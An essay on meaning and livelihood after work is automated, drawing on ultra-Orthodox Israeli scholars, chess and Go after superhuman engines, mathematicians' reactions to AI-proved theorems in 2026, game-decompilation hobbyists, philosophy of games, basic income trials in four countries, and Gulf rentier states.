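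A large community has honoured these men's unpaid work for decades, which most predictions that people without jobs will lack purpose do not allow for. I would not conclude that the respect they enjoy is fake, or that they are all secretly miserable. But the community has relied on a shared faith, separate schools and few ways to leave, and a secular society might not want to accept those conditions. The community's women also still need jobs, so it is not an example of a whole community that lives without work.

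### The quarrel over taxes and the army

Other Israelis object to the cost. The Israel Democracy Institute estimated that the ultra-Orthodox were 14% of the working-age population in 2023 but produced 4% of tax revenue (Sokol, 2025, *Study*). It calculated that their low employment would cost the average non-ultra-Orthodox worker an extra 3,540 shekels in tax in 2025.

Since the war that began in October 2023, military service has become the more bitter subject. Reservists have served several tours, while only 2,560 ultra-Orthodox men enlisted in 2024. All Israel News cites a projection that the ultra-Orthodox share of Israelis eligible for service will rise from 23.5% to 40% by 2050. The exemption, which once covered a few hundred scholars, would then cover a large part of each year's potential recruits.

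Many ultra-Orthodox Jews answer that students defend the country through study, and that the army would draw young men away from religious life. The concern about the army has some basis. Cahaner and Malach note that most of the men officially counted as ultra-Orthodox recruits no longer identify as ultra-Orthodox, though some may have stopped before they enlisted.

Regev and Miletzky begin their report by objecting that people use economic data to portray the whole community as a threat to Israel's future. They estimate the ultra-Orthodox population at 1.31 million, against Cahaner and Malach's 1.45 million, and expect slower growth than official forecasts do. They also suggest that men's employment has suffered because parliament has not settled the legal status of students. If so, the fight over the exemption may be keeping some men out of jobs their critics want them to take.

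In June 2024 Israel's High Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting students from the draft. In July 2026 parliament temporarily banned the arrest of ultra-Orthodox men who evaded the draft, despite the army's pleas (Nerozzi, 2026, *Knesset passes bill banning arrest of ultra-orthodox Jews who refuse to serve*). In December the ultra-Orthodox politician Yitzhak Goldknopf was still protesting that Torah students were in prison (The Jerusalem Post, *Yashar, UTJ advance plans to enshrine haredi IDF draft exemption*).

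By then the ultra-Orthodox had a strong bargaining position, because the election of 27 October 2026 had left neither Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nor his main opponent, the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot, with a majority. Ynet's *Netanyahu ally offers Eisenkot path to PM, demands Haredi draft exemption* (2026) reported that United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party allied with Netanyahu, planned to offer Eisenkot its support in exchange for a draft exemption law. Eisenkot had campaigned for secular and liberal votes. Within days, one of his partners, who had vetoed working with the ultra-Orthodox, dropped that veto, according to AFP's *Israel opposition touts progress ousting Netanyahu after U-turn on ultra-Orthodox* (2026).

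Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026) set out the emerging terms on 3 December. A new Basic Law (Israel has these instead of a constitution) would permanently exempt Torah students from the draft. Men who were not studying would have to enlist, and those who served would get permanent benefits. Eisenkot also offered the party the power to block legislation and the state budget, according to Israel National News' *Eisenkot's sweeping offer to the haredim* (2026).

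Members of Eisenkot's own party were furious. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s conscription deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions* (2026) reported that some called the terms "spitting in the faces of those who serve", and that his negotiators replied that changing the government required concessions. Under the draft, a committee would decide who counted as a student. A lawyer the negotiators had hired to make the plan legally sound thought the High Court would reject it, according to Israel National News' *Anger in Eisenkot's party* (2026). As of 4 December, the rabbis had not yet approved the deal.

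The anger fits the general finding that people are more inclined to help those who seem willing to contribute. It is an imperfect guide to a world where AI does the work, because much of it concerns the risk of dying in a war, and no worker's taxes would have to rise if machines produced enough to support everyone. Despite the resentment, the ultra-Orthodox were able to defend their share because both sides needed their votes. People who cannot vote in a country would not have that protection there.

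## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines became better

Huge numbers of people still play chess, even though no human can beat the best programs. Study of the Talmud could likewise continue even if a machine surpassed human scholars. But when AI began to outdo mathematicians in 2026, many young mathematicians started to think about leaving the field.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov kept playing for almost eight years and was still ranked first in the world when he retired in 2005. By then the programs' lead over human players was growing, and today a free program on a phone can beat any human.

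Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are idle. Strong machines clearly didn't drive these players away, but they probably didn't attract them either, since much of the growth followed the lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* in 2020.

Prize money at the top of chess has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, or about $7 million in 2024 dollars, while Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for $2.5 million in 2024. Deep Blue probably didn't cause the drop, because the prize fund had already fallen to about $1.5 million by 1995. Players can also enter new events, such as a $1.5 million tournament at the Esports World Cup in 2025.

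Chess players also play better than they used to. In 2021 the free chess site Lichess compared the moves in world championship games with an engine's choices, and found that the average error had shrunk over the decades and was smallest in that year's match. Some of this improvement comes from players memorising openings that engines have worked out, and the improvement began long before 1997.

### Go after AlphaGo

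AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo. Professionals also tried more new moves, and their new moves were more often good.

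The best Go players still earn well. Shin Jin-seo, the top South Korean, won about 1.44 billion won in 2022, slightly more than the 1.41 billion Lee won in 2014, though prices rose by about 14% in between. Participation appears to have fallen, at least in Japan, where the annual *White Paper on Leisure* estimated that about 2.5 million people played Go in 2015 and 1.3 million in 2022. But around 10 million Japanese played in the early 1980s, so the game had been losing players for decades before AlphaGo.

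Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. In 2024, he told *The New York Times* that losing to AlphaGo had felt like the collapse of his whole world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art, and thought machines had taken much of the creativity out of it.

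Most professionals kept playing, unlike Lee. Someone who plays to beat other people loses little when machines become better than humans. But Lee seems to have wanted to play Go as well as anything could, which was no longer possible for a human after 2016.

### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematics changed much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

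Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that it grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories thought it too urgent for wider consultation. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians use them to gain understanding.

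*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, sets out the reasoning behind a joint warning by 25 Fields medalists. A famous open problem serves as a landmark. Solving one usually takes a new idea, which others then discuss and simplify until it reaches textbooks, sometimes decades later. Machines can produce a stream of true-or-false verdicts without any of this happening. Professors also give students problems to develop the abilities they need for research, and a machine's answer doesn't help students develop them.

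The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November illustrates the worry. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in about six weeks, in roughly 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The computer had confirmed every step before people understood why the proof works. Around the same time, an Italian who had worked on the problem independently for nearly twelve years rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

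More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though its proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford, who admits that he too fears for his job, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

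### What young mathematicians said

Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians, who lack the job security of Fields medallists (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, and about 85% were graduate students and the rest postdocs. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further results. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the survey's main figures.

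| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the past couple of months | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| If AI solved a problem they had worked on | 33% very unhappy | 2% very happy |

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They sent it through mailing lists and group chats, so people who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Reporting a lower chance of staying also doesn't mean that someone has decided to leave.

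It is harder to tell whether these people fear losing their income or the point of their work, though many clearly fear for their income. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Of those with AI subscriptions, 62% paid for them themselves, and several said they used AI only to keep up. Academic posts are positional goods, like the houses by the lake, so everyone can pay for faster research without improving anyone's chances of getting a post.

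Some respondents also described losses that had nothing to do with money. One had used AI to solve several questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed the struggle. Another compared a ready-made proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which she could cross without touching the rock in the valley below. A third still had the job but felt insulted by the loss of standing when professors handed over AI-written proofs to check, a demotion "from collaborator to machine checker".

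Others were fairly relaxed. One wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then leave because a machine does it better. A few hoped that the pressure to publish would ease and that universities would hire better teachers.

Some established mathematicians expect plenty of work to remain. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about judgement, explanation and shared understanding. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, predicts that there will be too few people to do all the jobs that need doing. Young mathematicians have reason to be sceptical. One could not imagine anyone funding large numbers of people to digest AI proofs, and suspected that the idea came mostly from tenured professors.

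### A hobby without wages

Volunteers who rebuild old video games had no salaries or posts to lose, so their reaction is a useful check. In matching decompilation, hobbyists take a game whose original source code the public has never seen and write new code until it compiles into exactly the same program. Some do it to run the game on new machines, others to preserve it or to find tricks for finishing it faster. A moderately sized game used to take a team several years.

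The site decomp.dev opened in 2024 to track these projects, with progress bars meant to motivate contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site was shutting down because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026) says the site only partly closed, removing its public index and refusing new projects but still tracking existing ones. Some other groups gave up altogether, according to McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026).

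Encounter thought AI could speed up the work considerably with human guidance and review, but the problem was how other people used it. Some took half-finished projects, had AI complete them and gave little back. Others rushed to release a barely working version while the original team was still at work. A progress bar that had once recorded months of human effort became a "hollow numbers game".

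So an activity can lose its point for people even if it never paid them, and a basic income would not have helped these volunteers. Machine superiority alone may not have done the damage, since the community might have survived with better manners or stricter rules about copying. People who only wanted to play the games benefited by getting them years sooner.

### Contests and results

Chess players and mathematicians are trying to achieve different things. A chess tournament exists to find out which *person* plays best, and stronger machines don't change that. A research mathematician is usually trying to establish something nobody knows, and a hobbyist rebuilding a game wants code that works. A machine can achieve either goal before they do, and then no person can be the first to achieve it.

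The rules on cheating show the same difference. Chess organisers search players for hidden phones, because a move from an engine would spoil the contest. If a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would be just as good and would make headlines. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, is an exception. Its international federation allows engines, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

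Mathematicians can refuse to use AI, but they can't make a rule that protects them the way chess rules protect players. One respondent who avoided AI was still afraid to commit to a problem, because somebody else might solve it with a single prompt. Another had dropped at least two projects for the same reason. The International Mathematical Olympiad is closer to chess, because the organisers already know the answers to the problems and the school pupils who compete lose nothing if a machine can solve them too.

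People do the same activity for different reasons, so the activity alone doesn't reliably predict who will be hurt when machines become better at it. Lee played a game with something like a researcher's ambition, while a mathematician who just wanted to know the answer can still learn it. Some hobbyists decompile games purely for the challenge, which they can still do. A better predictor is whether a person would be satisfied if somebody else got the result.

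### Games as chosen obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the standard definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978): "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could easily carry it there. The rules forbid this, and she accepts them because without them there would be no golf.

Suits then imagined a Utopia in which people can instantly have anything they want, and concluded that only games would be left to do. Someone who built a house by hand there would be playing a game, since he could have had the house without the work. So would a scientist who chose not to look up an answer, much as people who enjoy crosswords don't look at the solution.

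On this view, a mathematician could respond to AI by not asking it for answers. Training may already be moving in that direction. One respondent urged professors to give doctoral students suitable problems even if ChatGPT could solve them, because students learn through small projects. Such problems are chosen obstacles, but they serve a practical purpose, at least as long as anyone needs trained mathematicians.

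The obvious objection is that the mathematician wanted to discover something, and solving a puzzle that has already been solved is a poor replacement. Suits raised this problem near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the people of his Utopia learn that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives are not worth living. In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka replied that achieving something difficult is valuable in itself, even when the goal is trivial. People admire Kasparov, for example, although checkmate serves no practical purpose.

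Hurka's reply works well for chess players and for anyone who loved mathematics mainly for its difficulty. It offers less to someone who wanted to be first or to be useful, because she would have to pretend that she was. The man restoring an unwanted chair in a guaranteed job has the same problem. He could enjoy the carpentry as a game only if he stopped thinking that somebody needed him to do it.

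### A life of games

The philosopher John Danaher built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that people should welcome the end of work and that a life of games could be a good one. He thinks paid work is bad in ways that individual workers can't fix, because most have little autonomy and answer to a superior. People can also find excellence, community and status in leisure, but he thinks they often don't because jobs take up their time.

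Chess supports part of his case. Millions of people work hard at a skill that machines have surpassed, and they get friends, rivals and a rating from it. But nearly all of them also have a job, school or a family that needs them, so their enjoyment of chess doesn't show that people could build whole lives around games. A rating also depends on beating others, and half the players in any club will always be rated below its median.

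A more serious problem is that games rarely meet anyone else's needs. A nurse's work makes her patients better off, but a chess player's win helps no one else. Danaher himself worries about a version of this problem, that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual achievements such as relieving suffering and discovering truths. The best answer available to him is that players need each other. A club needs someone to open the hall and teach beginners, and a player who stays home leaves an opponent without a game. Being needed in this way may be enough for many people, as volunteering in retirement may be, but some would notice that it matters less than keeping patients alive.

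### Losses that nothing makes up for

Danaher makes the common argument that leisure can supply what work supplies now. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) accepts that good alternatives to work exist but denies that this settles the question for people who have already built their lives around a job.

Scripter's argument has two parts. The first is that because people are expected to work, a person who loses a job while many others keep theirs also loses standing, whatever hobbies are available. The second is that meaning comes from commitments and identities that people form over years and can't replace at will. A trucker who thinks of the road as his life may agree that gardening is worthwhile but find no meaning in it. Scripter compares losing such a career to grief, in which people have to work out again who they are.

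Several survey answers fit this description. One mathematician worried that AI had made papers that took countless hours to write less valuable, because a model could now produce many of them from one prompt. A new hobby would not restore the value of those hours. Similarly, Lee could take up other things after he retired, but none would make him the best Go player in the world again.

Retirees are the best evidence against Scripter's claim, since most of them stopped doing work they had done for years without a lasting fall in wellbeing. He could answer that most of them chose to stop, and that his claim is about people pushed out halfway through a career. People forced to retire do fare worse, which supports him.

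However, a loss that "cannot be made up" could be one where nothing replaces what was lost, or one that leaves the person's life worse overall. A widow who remarries happily has not replaced her first husband, but her life may still be as good as before. Scripter makes a convincing case that losses of the first kind will be common. He gives much less reason to think that people will be permanently worse off overall, and he says himself that some will form new projects, though for others the change may be slow or never complete.

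He also limits his argument to the transition. People who have never worked, and whose neighbours have never worked, may have nothing to grieve for.

### Changing what people want

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that advanced technology could make much more than jobs unnecessary. People exercise partly to be fit, study partly to know things, and look after children partly because the children need it. If a pill kept people fit and a robot were the better parent, exercise and parenting would lose much of their practical purpose. Games would remain, but so many other activities would become games that Suits's Utopia might arrive whether or not people wanted it.

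Bostrom thinks people there could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and some purposes that machines cannot serve for them. If a woman's dying father wants *her* to sing at his funeral, a recording won't do, even if it sounds better. Traditions and promises also often require a particular person's effort.

People could also create purposes by changing themselves. Bostrom imagines technology that lets them alter their moods and desires directly. The simplest use would be to get rid of boredom, but a mathematician could also give herself a strong desire to prove theorems unaided. The desire would have an artificial origin, but only her own effort could satisfy it, so she would have a real reason to think.

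Many readers will feel that giving someone a new desire is cheating, since a person can be content with a life that has nothing good in it. A drug that made the villagers of Marienthal cheerful would have left them idle and poor. Bostrom's distinction between feeling a purpose and having one partly answers this objection. The mathematician's new desire leads her to do something difficult and, if Hurka is right, worthwhile, whereas the cheerful villager still does nothing. People also already shape desires by slower means, such as moving to the country to break a habit or sending a child to music lessons hoping she will love the violin.

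Who makes the change seems a more troubling question than whether the change is artificial. Ultra-Orthodox communities bring boys to want a life of study using only schools and approval. A government or company that could alter desires directly could do far more, and might find it cheaper to make people content with a small share of the wealth than to give them a larger one. Those people would then have no wish to complain. Bostrom's mathematician chose her desire and could presumably reverse it. Without both of those protections, her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the change had been good for her.

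## Basic income trials

The best-known proposal for life after work is a basic income, and charities and governments have already tried many versions of it. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 over a decade. Most were small, and of the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, only four paid 500 people or more.

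Four trials, in the United States, Germany, Finland and Kenya, are especially useful here because they paid people for at least two years and covered more than money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports on OpenResearch's trial around Dallas and Chicago. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) covers Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen. Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, ran the Finnish trial and published its final results in 2020. The charity GiveDirectly is still paying the Kenyan participants, and *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were doing after about two years.

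| | United States | Germany | Finland | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21–40 | 107 people living alone, aged 21–40 | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25–58 | Every adult in 44 villages |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month | About $23 a month |
| Length | 3 years, 2020–23 | 3 years, 2021–24 | 2 years, 2017–18 | 12 years, from 2018 |
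| Comparison group | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people with no regular payment | About 173,000 other unemployed people | 100 villages with no payments |

Several of the people behind these trials favoured basic income. The charity that financed the German trial also campaigns for basic income, and two of the five Kenya researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. When the American trial was conceived, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was president of the company that financed it, and he expected some form of basic income to be introduced one day. The American results are easier to trust because they disappointed many supporters of basic income.

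### Hours and jobs

On average, the American recipients worked 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, or about 5% less, and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. Most of the reduction came from people who left their main job or took longer to find another, perhaps because low-paid jobs seldom let people choose their hours. The gap between the two groups grew during the trial, then seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients were looking harder for work.

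Recipients in the German trial mostly kept working as before. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no fall in employment and only a small shift towards part-time work, which could be due to chance. In UBIE's *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth*, an interview on the campaign group's website, a project member says hours did not fall at all, a slightly stronger claim than the papers make. Government employment records matched what recipients told the researchers, so recipients were not hiding a drop in work. According to WU Vienna, both the public and academic experts had expected people to cut back much more.

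In Finland, the economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found that recipients worked about as many days in the first year as other unemployed people, even though they could keep the whole €560 if they took a job. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the comparison group. But the government had just tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, which affected that group more, so the extra days may have little to do with the basic income.

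In Kenya, total working hours did not change, but people did less paid farm work for others and spent more time running their own businesses, especially shops. The number of non-farm businesses rose by a quarter, and their combined profits, before subtracting the value of the family's own labour, nearly doubled. Such a result is not unusual for a poor country. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which finds that recipients worked more on average.

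### Time, friends and money

OpenResearch asked its American participants to record whole days in a phone app. The largest share of the time they gained went to leisure, with smaller increases in travel other than commuting and in managing their finances. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. The time they spent with friends, with children or alone did not clearly change. The strongest sign of a social effect was a drop in time "with my boss", but this could be due to chance.

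Some people had hoped that cash would let workers hold out for better jobs, retrain or start businesses. The American recipients became more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more likely to start one. They earned no more degrees overall, though those in their twenties may have studied a little more. Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 features of people's jobs, from scheduling to discrimination, and could rule out even small improvements in overall job quality.

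The German recipients spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends than the comparison group did, an increase of about 15%. They may also have slept longer, though only one of the two ways of estimating this gives a clear result. Since they worked about as much as before, the money probably helped their social lives more than any extra free time did. They spent €188 more a month on travel and €37 more on leisure activities. They also saved more than a third of the payment and gave 7–8% of it to relatives, friends and charities. Volunteering rose by less than half an hour a week and satisfaction with their social lives rose slightly, but both increases could be due to chance.

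Finnish recipients told interviewers that they felt less lonely and trusted other people more. The Kenyan evidence on social ties is indirect. People put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the pot. People in villages that received money also reported seeing fewer neighbours who drank every day. In Marienthal, by contrast, people withdrew from their clubs, but the comparison is limited because the Kenyans had gained an income and kept their work.

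### Feeling better, for a while or for good

The American gains in wellbeing faded quickly. Recipients were more satisfied and in better spirits during the first year, but by the second year the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. By the end they scored slightly below the comparison group, though not significantly so. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. A companion study by Sarah Miller and others ruled out all but a very small overall improvement in mental health, of at most 0.028 standard deviations.

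In Germany the gains were large and lasted. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and sense of purpose by 0.25. A gain of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it. Eighteen months after the last payment, the combined gain was nearly as large as during the trial. The exception was satisfaction with income, which rose by 0.68 standard deviations in the first six months, but that gain had halved by the end of the payments and was no longer clear afterwards.

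These German effects are surprisingly large. Bohmann and colleagues report that the Swedish lottery study found that $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations in the long run. The Germans received €43,200 in total, roughly half as much, but their life satisfaction, measured with the same kind of question, rose by 0.35 standard deviations, ten times as much. Bohmann and colleagues think a regular payment does more good than a windfall because people can plan around it and are reminded every month that they are secure. That may be true, but the German trial had only 107 recipients, so it would be wise to wait for another trial before relying on a difference this large.

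Kela surveyed both groups in the Finnish trial once, by telephone, shortly before the payments ended. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less depression and mental strain. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, so the differences may partly reflect who chose to respond. A single survey also cannot show whether the gains were fading.

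In Kenya, depression fell substantially, and people placed themselves about a fifth of a step higher on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they can imagine. These results come from late 2019 and early 2020, when the payments had about ten years left to run, so they are weak evidence about whether the gains fade. People promised twelve years of payments also felt less in control of their lives, even though they were happier, a result Banerjee and colleagues call puzzling. German recipients, by contrast, felt more autonomous. One possible explanation is that the Kenyans had become aware of how much depended on a foreign charity, but this is speculation.

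### Why the results differ

How poor people were at the start explains much of what happened in Kenya. In the year before the trial, 85% of households had gone hungry at least once, and few people could borrow enough to open a shop. The payments let them do work they could not afford to do before. Few Germans with a steady job were kept from work by a lack of money.

Poverty does not explain the difference between the American and German results, because the Americans were poorer and gained less. The size of the payments explains a little of it. They raised household incomes by about 40% in America and by 46–110% in Germany. If equal percentage gains in income bring equal gains in satisfaction, as in Stevenson's data, the German payments should have raised satisfaction 1.1 to 2.2 times as much as the American ones. This could explain an effect twice as large, but not why only the German payments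 had a lasting effect.

Bohmann and colleagues put more weight on who controlled the money. The Germans lived alone when the trial began and could spend it as they liked. The average American recipient lived in a household of three, so the payment might go on a child's shoes or a partner's car repair. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers cite a Ugandan study in which cash did not improve girls' mental health when they had to spend it on their families' basic needs. A more direct test would be whether the Americans who lived alone kept their early gains.

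The German team also suggests that some Americans lost the latent benefits of work when they left their jobs, and that this offset the good the money did. This is unlikely to be a major cause, because too few people stopped working. Suppose the money alone had improved everyone's mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, as it did in Germany. To cancel that average gain, the 3.9% who stopped working would each have had to get worse by almost eight standard deviations, which is implausible. Jahoda may still be right about those individuals.

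The comparison groups differed too. OpenResearch's letters offered "$50 or more" a month, and people in the comparison group got $50. The German organisers advertised €1,200, more than two million people registered, and the comparison group knew they had missed out. Their disappointment could have made the payments look more beneficial than they were. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients' mental health improved over time, while the comparison group's barely changed. This is a good answer for mental health but a weaker one for purpose in life, the German finding that matters most for a future without work. About half of the difference in purpose arose because the comparison group's score fell, and the result is only weakly significant without an adjustment for participants' starting scores, so it is one of the least certain German findings.

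Finland's trial mainly tested the effect of removing conditions, because €560 was close to what recipients would have got in unemployment benefits. They no longer had to prove that they deserved the money and, if the survey is right, they felt better for it, much as unemployed Germans did when they reached pension age.

How long payments last also matters, as two other groups in the Kenyan trial show. Adults in 80 more villages received the same daily amount for only two years, and those in another 71 villages received about $500 as a lump sum. By the time the researchers visited, all three groups had received about the same total. The villages with two-year payments had started fewer businesses than those with lump sums, and probably fewer than those with twelve-year payments. Someone who needs two years to save for a shop has less reason to open one if the money then stops. Depression fell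 in all three groups, but only about half as much among people paid a lump sum as among those promised twelve years of payments.

Paying whole villages also changed the local economy in ways that paying scattered individuals cannot. Neighbours had money to spend at new shops, wages for farm and building work rose, and more people moved in. If GiveDirectly had paid only one household in each village, that household might have been just as keen to open a shop but would have had poorer customers.

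### Freedom, or pay without the rest

Supporters take these results as evidence that cash gives people security and freedom without making them idle. Mureithi (2026) makes this case in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, writing for BIEN, an international basic income network. Mureithi concedes that some of the American gains faded and that cash alone cannot solve every problem, and also warns that a guaranteed payment could help technology companies win acceptance for automation while they keep its profits.

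The four trials support the claim about idleness fairly well, since none led large numbers of people to stop working. The Americans' cut of 1.4 hours a week is a cost to taxpayers, but many people would consider the extra rest a benefit. The evidence for security is more mixed. The Germans built up savings and felt freer, while the Americans spent nearly everything and ended with no more wealth than the comparison group, and perhaps slightly more debt. For people on low incomes, three years of extra money may make those years easier but bring little lasting benefit.

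Critics answer that a payment replaces wages but none of the latent benefits of work. In OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), the economist Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute says it is better for people to contribute through the labour market than to "just get a check from the government". He would top up low wages instead. If someone lost a $40,000 job to automation and could only find one that paid $25,000, the government could make up the $15,000 difference. The worker would still get whatever the new job offered besides pay, but only as long as an employer was willing to hire them for $25,000.

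The American time diaries support the critics. Recipients who gained time did not spend it on study, care, volunteering or anything else that looks like a replacement for a job. The claim of "none of the latent benefits" seems too strong for Germany, where recipients saw more of their friends and reported more purpose. But 94% of the Germans were working when the trial began, and they went on working. Their satisfaction with work rose in the second half of the trial. They had the routine and company of a job as well as the money, so their wellbeing shows what cash adds to work, not whether cash can replace it. The camp experiment in Bangladesh is better evidence on that question because it compared a job with equal pay for no job, and the cash alone did much less than the job.

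Supporters and critics disagree partly because they have different people in mind. Supporters are mostly right about people who have work and need security. Critics are concerned with people who would have only the payment, and hardly anyone in these trials was in that position for long. The unemployed Finns came closest, but they were already out of work when the trial began, so it could not show how losing a job would affect people with a guaranteed income.

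### Paying people who lost work to AI

The AI Dividend, a small American pilot that began in March 2026, gives $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities because of AI. BIEN's *The term “basic Income” in this article* (2026) reproduces a report that the organisers had $300,000 and planned to pay 25 to 50 people. That would pay 25 people for the full year. The organisers hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing AI companies to contribute. BIEN objects to calling the pilot a basic income, presumably because it goes only to a chosen group.

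By May the pilot had nearly 50 participants and was combining the money with retraining, according to *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026). One participant, who had sent out hundreds of job applications, wrote that the programme gave him structure and hope. He was also helping to build a chatbot for newly unemployed people, so some of the structure may have come from that project. The pilot can help its participants, but because it is small and includes retraining, it can't show much about the effects of cash alone.

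Its participants are also retraining for jobs that they expect to exist. Participants in all the larger trials could expect jobs to exist too. An American who quit in the second year could look for work in the third, and many did. Someone who lives on a payment because no employer needs them may feel differently about the same $1,000, and no trial has been able to reproduce that situation.

Most recipients also knew when the money would stop. A 30-year-old would be rash to abandon a career for three years of payments, so a permanent income would probably affect work more than the trials did. It might also bring greater benefits, since people could plan a different kind of life around money they trusted to continue. Kenya's twelve years of payments are much closer to a permanent income. But recipients there were poor and used the money to start businesses, which people would have little reason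 to do in a rich country where machines did the work.

Finally, recipients lived among people with jobs, and paying a few people could not change what their neighbours expected. The American trial may even have strengthened the norm to work. Vivalt and colleagues cite a companion study in which recipients valued work more than the comparison group did, and thought less of people who didn't work. Recipients were also more likely to say that they had a disability, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. They may have seen a doctor more often, but Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that some people without a job may have wanted a reason for it that others would accept.

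## Gulf oil states: sharing wealth that needs little labour

The people in the basic income trials lived in countries that still needed their work. Citizens of the Gulf oil states are closer to the position that AI might put everyone in. Their countries depend largely on oil and gas, which take few people to produce, and foreigners do most of the other work. Political scientists use the term rentier state for a state that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have shared this income with their citizens for decades, and far less of it with foreigners, while giving citizens little or no say in government.

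### Who does the work

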